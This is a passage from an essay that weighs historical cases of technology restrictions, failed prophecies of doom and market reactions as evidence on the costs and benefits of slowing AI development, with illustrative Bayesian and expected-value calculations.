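| Germ weapons | Pentagon, its own programme | One class of weapon | None | Nuclear weapons | On paper | Slowly | Rival cheated, no defeat |
| DDT ban | Makers, direct. Borlaug, professional | One insecticide | Six months | Other insecticides | No | By permit | Little cost |
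| Sri Lanka's ban | Scientists, little. Tea growers, direct | Most farm chemicals | Weeks | Far too few | No | Yes, but too late | Severe cost to farmers |
| German nuclear exit | Grid operators and industry, direct | A quarter of electricity | Days for eight reactors | Coal, gas, imports | No | No | Real cost |
| EU data protection law | Technology companies, direct | All personal data | Two years | Partial | All firms serving the EU | Slowly | Probably a real cost |

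The availability of substitutes seems to have mattered most. Wherever a restriction did little harm, people had another way to do the same job, such as testing warheads underground instead of in the atmosphere. Sri Lankan farmers had no adequate substitute for synthetic fertilizer and lost a third of their rice. A substitute can also be harmful in itself, as coal was when it replaced nuclear power in Germany. The breadth of a restriction mattered largely because a broad one removes the substitutes too.

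Short notice did little harm by itself. The Cambridge moratorium and the test ban took effect quickly and did little damage, while app developers had two years to prepare for the data protection law and still launched far fewer apps. Notice helps when people need time to develop a substitute, as they did for CFCs.

Whether a restriction also bound foreign rivals affected who bore the losses more than how large the losses were. American CFC producers and stem cell researchers lost ground to foreign rivals when the US government acted alone, but the joint phase-out of CFCs was costly too. Being able to reverse a restriction helped only when governments did so in time.

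These patterns are suggestive at best. With twelve cases and six features, some pattern would probably appear by chance, and anyone who fills in such a table already knows how each case ended.

### What a warning is worth as evidence

Suppose that warnings of ruin precede 90 per cent of the restrictions that turn out ruinous and 60 per cent of those that turn out harmless. These figures are invented, because nobody has counted. A warning is then 1.5 times as likely before a ruinous restriction as before a harmless one. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, multiplies the odds of ruin by that ratio. If the chance of ruin was 2 per cent before anyone gave a warning:

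odds before = 2 ÷ 98 = 0.0204

odds after = 0.0204 × (0.90 ÷ 0.60) = 0.0306

probability after = 0.0306 ÷ 1.0306 ≈ 3 per cent

The warning adds only one percentage point because industries give such warnings so often. A regulator would learn more from silence. On the same figures, 10 per cent of ruinous restrictions and 40 per cent of harmless ones come without a warning, so silence divides the odds of ruin by four and lowers the probability to about 0.5 per cent.

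The result changes a great deal if the forecaster has less reason to exaggerate. The figures here are also invented:

| Who gives the warning | Before ruinous restrictions | Before harmless ones | Odds multiplied by | 2 per cent becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A company, to its regulator | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 3% |
| A company, to its investors as well | 50% | 10% | 5 | 9% |
| An expert with no stake | 70% | 7% | 10 | 17% |

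Coleman's *How Cheap Is Corporate Talk?* (2017) shows that companies warned the regulator about an ethanol rule much more readily than they warned investors. Of the 16 companies that opposed the rule, 13 told the regulator about more harms than they told investors about, and together the 16 listed more than three times as many harms to the regulator. Companies that stood to gain from the rule showed no such gap, so the difference is not just due to how people write filings.

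In its annual report for 1970, which Lee Iacocca signed with Henry Ford II, Ford told shareholders it had "no doubt that our industry will continue to grow". Coleman points out that this does not strictly contradict Ford's warning to Congress, because the company may have expected its warnings to soften the law.

Companies that exaggerate can still be right about part of a rule. The ethanol law required 500 million gallons of fuel from sources such as grasses and farm waste in 2012, and producers made none. A regulator who ignored the oil companies because they always complain would have missed this shortfall.

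Repeated warnings are also weaker evidence than they seem. If five companies each reached the same conclusion independently, and each warning multiplied the odds by 1.5, the probability would rise from 2 per cent to about 13 per cent. If all five were quoting the same consultants, it would rise only to about 3 per cent.

### How little twelve cases can establish

The starting figure of 2 per cent could not have come from the twelve cases in the table. If ruin follows a fraction p of restrictions, the chance of seeing none in 12 independent cases is (1 − p)^12. The usual 95 per cent limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

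limit with 12 cases = 1 − 0.05^(1/12) ≈ 22 per cent

limit with 40 cases = 1 − 0.05^(1/40) ≈ 7 per cent

Twelve cases without ruin are compatible with a true rate of ruin above one in five. The rate may be far lower, but anyone who thinks so needs other reasons, such as knowledge of how economies adapt. It would take about 150 independent cases without ruin to bring the upper limit on the rate down to 2 per cent.

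The limit also depends on what counts as a case. The original exhaust limits did not take effect on time, Concorde never became the competitor that Magruder described, and Borlaug did not forecast starvation from a ban on DDT alone. In Cambridge and in the stem cell dispute, few people predicted ruin. Without those five cases, at most seven remain in which a restriction tested a forecast of ruin, and the limit rises to 35 per cent. Keeping all twelve but counting Sri Lanka's harvest as ruin gives a limit of about 34 per cent.

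The cases are not independent either. Seven date from 1963 to 1976 and involve the United States, which was rich enough to absorb mistakes. One official, William Ruckelshaus, made the main decisions on exhaust and DDT. If the twelve cases count as only six independent ones, the limit is 39 per cent.

Nor are they a random sample. Famous disputes are over-represented, and governments tend to drop the restrictions that look most dangerous. Suppose that officials consider 100 restrictions, of which 10 would be ruinous. They recognise and drop eight of those, and also drop 20 harmless ones by mistake:

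ruinous share of all proposals = 10 ÷ 100 = 10 per cent

ruinous share of those adopted = 2 ÷ 72 ≈ 3 per cent

A historian who studies only adopted restrictions will find a rate of about 3 per cent. The right figure is 10 per cent for a proposal that officials have not yet examined, and many AI proposals are still at that stage.

### Why a low probability does not settle the decision

A 3 per cent chance of ruin may be too high to accept or well worth accepting, depending on the size of the loss and what the restriction prevents. Suppose, again with invented figures, that ruin would cost $10 trillion and that there is also an even chance of a lesser cost of $400 billion:

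expected cost of ruin = 0.03 × $10 trillion = $300 billion

expected lesser cost = 0.50 × $400 billion = $200 billion

total = $500 billion

Now suppose that the restriction makes an AI catastrophe costing $100 trillion less likely. The restriction's total cost is $500 billion, so it is worth having if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than half a percentage point (0.005 × $100 trillion = $500 billion). If an expert with no stake had raised the chance of ruin to 17 per cent, the total cost would be $1.9 trillion, and the restriction would have to lower the chance of catastrophe by more than 1.9 points.

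In this example the lesser cost is two-fifths of the total, although campaigners would rarely mention it. People who argue only about whether ruin will come leave it out, as they would have left out Germany's deaths from coal smoke.

Multiplying probability by loss is less useful when the probability is tiny and the loss enormous, because the answer then depends on a guess about the size of the loss. According to Astral Codex Ten, nobody has a good theory of where this problem begins. The problem affects both sides, since some people treat human extinction as an almost unlimited loss and others say the same of losing the future that a permanent ban on AI would prevent.

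### Does AI belong with past regulations?

All of this assumes that past restrictions are a fair comparison. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, an essay from a group that researches the future of AI, argues that they are. Its main example is American nuclear power. In 1973 the Atomic Energy Commission expected reactors to supply 55.8 per cent of the country's electricity by 2000. Regulation made new reactors uneconomical, nuclear power stayed at about 20 per cent, and the economy kept growing. The essay concedes that regulation probably slowed growth. It does not count deaths from the fossil fuels burned instead, and Germany's experience suggests there were many.

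The essay was a response to forecasts about a world that never gets advanced AI. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, had estimated an over 50 per cent chance that such a world would face mass death or severe decline within a century. But he also thought that short, carefully designed pauses could make AI much safer without adding too much to the risk of social collapse. His forecast therefore applies to a permanent ban and has little bearing on the kind of slowdown that Amodei proposes.

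People who reject the comparison with past regulation say that AI will add to growth in almost every industry, so pausing it would be more like pausing electricity in 1880 than like limiting one chemical. *From AI boom to economic bust* (2026), an opinion article by an Oxford academic in The Korea Times, disputes that the gains would be so widespread. It argues that manufacturing, law and banking make up about 20 per cent of the American economy, so doubling productivity there would raise total output by only 20 per cent, and that AI would do little for care work or construction.

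Even a 20 per cent gain, spread over ten years, would add about 1.8 percentage points a year to American growth, nearly doubling it. The article also cites an estimate by its author's research group that up to half of American and British jobs are vulnerable to automation, which is hard to reconcile with an effect confined to a fifth of the economy. AI could plausibly become a general source of growth, but people often overestimate how much an economy will depend on a new technology, as the Atomic Energy Commission did in its forecast.

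The premise about military power is harder to test. President Trump has said that "whoever wins AI, wins". AI Impacts argues that when regulation destroys a centre of innovation, the work seldom moves abroad, because such centres are hard to build. During the pandemic, Russia and China approved vaccines sooner than Western countries did, but their vaccines were less effective. These points offer only weak reassurance about AI, because China already has capable laboratories, about seven months behind, and would not need American laboratories to move there. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* makes the more relevant argument that Chinese companies would have less American work to learn from. Past arms agreements don't settle the question, because governments mostly gave up weapons they thought they could spare.

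Some opponents of a pause expect it to lead to tyranny instead of defeat. Nora Belrose and Matthew Barnett, for example, have argued that enforcing an indefinite ban would probably require a global police state. AI Impacts answers that governments have restrained other frightening technologies for decades with ordinary laws, and that only a few companies can make the most advanced chips. But software is easy to copy, and a ban would be much harder to enforce if people could train dangerous models on ordinary computers. AI Impacts expects progress towards such training to slow sharply once money and talent leave the field. Its essay relies mostly on pauses of about 50 years, so it offers little evidence about permanent ones.

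Even if both premises are true, the record of compliance costs can still be relevant to AI. A rule that makes companies publish safety plans or report accidents resembles many past regulations, whatever the technology can do, so the record is a reasonable guide to what the rule would cost. The record is a poor guide to the cost of halting development, nearly all of which would be forgone benefits. The record's relevance therefore depends at least as much on the scope of the restriction as on the nature of the technology.

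An AI powerful enough to transform growth and warfare would also be more dangerous if it failed or someone misused it. Anyone who argues that a pause would be very harmful because AI is so powerful should also raise their estimate of the harm a pause might prevent.

### Failed prophecies of an AI catastrophe

People who doubt that AI is dangerous make a similar argument from history. Bailey lists failed prophecies and concludes that fears about AI deserve "a grain of salt". Besides nuclear war and famine, the list includes a 1970 forecast that three-quarters of animal species would be extinct by 2000 and a 2002 warning that oil production would peak around 2022, followed by war and starvation. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) makes a more careful version of the argument. It describes a common pattern in the many technological apocalypses that people have expected, but treats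 the plausibility of each one as a separate question.

algon33, in *the doomers were right*, describes the popular version before rebutting it: prophets of doom have always been wrong and the world has thrived, so people should distrust anyone who wants to halt a new technology. Astral Codex Ten answers with dangers that people took too lightly, including tobacco and leaded petrol. To justify a general discount, someone would have to survey past fears without bias and show that false alarms outnumber neglected dangers.

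The nearest thing to such a survey is Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms*. They collected 88 cases in which critics claimed that governments had regulated something harmless, and found that only four were false alarms. One was the American swine flu programme of 1976, which itself led to some deaths. About a third of the 88 turned out to be real dangers, and in another third the science was unsettled. But they counted a case as a false alarm only if there was at least "high confidence" that the danger did not exist. Cox objected in *Regulatory False Positives* (2007) that Hansen and Tickner had also labelled very uncertain risks as real.

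Under an equally strict standard, many forecasts that restriction would bring ruin would not count as false alarms. Ford's warning about 1975 would not, because the original limits did not take effect on time. Anyone who excuses industry's forecasts because they were not tested also has to excuse warnings of dangers that governments then acted to prevent.

Some reasons for discounting a forecast apply equally to both sides. A forecast of ruin deserves less weight if it gives no date or measurable outcome, if it comes from someone who gains by it, or if its evidence is a list of the other side's mistakes. Bailey also argues that people are terrible at foresight. If so, that is a reason to doubt confident forecasts about the effects of regulation as well as those about the effects of AI.

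Applying the same discount to both catastrophes can still change the decision. In the earlier example, suppose that the restriction lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe by one percentage point, a benefit of $1 trillion against a cost of $500 billion. Now cut both catastrophic terms to a tenth and leave the ordinary cost alone:

benefit = $1 trillion ÷ 10 = $100 billion

cost = $300 billion ÷ 10 + $200 billion = $230 billion

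The restriction no longer looks worthwhile. If we are sceptical of catastrophes in general, the decision depends on ordinary benefits and drawbacks, so scepticism helps whichever side those favour. A restriction that also prevented everyday fraud or accidents might still be worthwhile.

How much readers discount a forecast should depend on the evidence about that kind of forecast. Forecasts about restriction have failed partly because companies and customers had good reason to adapt once a rule took effect, and did. Bailey wants AI developers to learn by trial and error in the same way. That is sound advice for mistakes people can recover from, but a catastrophe that killed everyone would leave nobody to learn from it. This is a reason not to discount forecasts of such a catastrophe by the same amount as forecasts about restriction, though it does not make the catastrophe likely.

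When Dario Amodei and Sam Altman warn about AI, they are criticising their own product, which makes their warnings more credible than a carmaker's warning about exhaust rules. But their interests are still mixed, because an established company might welcome limits that hold back its challengers. According to Asianet Newsable's *AI Slowdown Debate Splits Tech CEOs* (2026), Nikesh Arora, who runs the security company Palo Alto Networks, called pacing "a ninja move" and suggested that it was partly a commercial strategy.

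### Questioning the forecast of an economic crash

The forecast that slowing AI would crash the markets, and the economy with them, is useful to question because share prices have already reacted to the idea.

- **Who is making the forecast, and what could they lose?** It comes mainly from investors and strategists. Jim Morrow, who runs the investment firm Callodine, told NDTV that there were "so many things to unravel" if a slowdown began. People with more directly at stake told investors something calmer. Hock Tan, whose company Broadcom makes AI chips, said that the debate had not changed his long-term outlook, though he had an obvious reason to reassure shareholders.
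- **What exactly do they predict?** Neither Morrow nor Anthony Saglimbene, who spoke of a "severe headwind", gave a figure or a date. A fall in share prices would fit their words, and so would a depression.
- **Which restriction do they mean?** A ban on new data centres would cut spending directly. A bill to pause their construction has been before Congress since June 2026 but has not become law. A limit on research into more capable models could leave the same chips busy serving customers. An investment strategist quoted in The Business Times' *AI slowdown calls from Anthropic, OpenAI may weigh on chip stocks* even thought that a slower pace would help companies to earn money from what they had already built.
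- **How much time and what substitutes would people have?** One executive told NDTV's *Could AI Development Finally Slow Down After Blue Sweep?* (2026) that capacity already under construction should support progress through 2028. That would give builders and lenders some time to adjust, although a company that has borrowed heavily against future growth may have no substitute for that growth.
- **What has happened so far?** Several large AI stocks fell by 4 to 8 per cent after Amodei's September essay. In November, after Democrats won the midterm elections, investors feared tighter limits and the S&P 500 fell by 4.4 per cent in a day. If its companies were worth about $65 trillion, they lost roughly $2.9 trillion. At 3 cents less spending a year for each dollar lost, that is about $86 billion, or 0.3 per cent of American output, if prices do not recover.
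- **What would happen without the restriction?** The Korea Times article expects the AI bubble to burst anyway. If it does, a slowdown might bring the crash forward or make it worse, and only that difference would be a cost of the slowdown.
- **How does the expected loss compare with the harm prevented?** Suppose that a slowdown has a 20 per cent chance of causing a recession that costs 2 per cent of a $30 trillion economy for two years. The expected loss is $240 billion. If an AI catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, the slowdown would have to lower its chance by 0.24 percentage points to make up for that loss alone.
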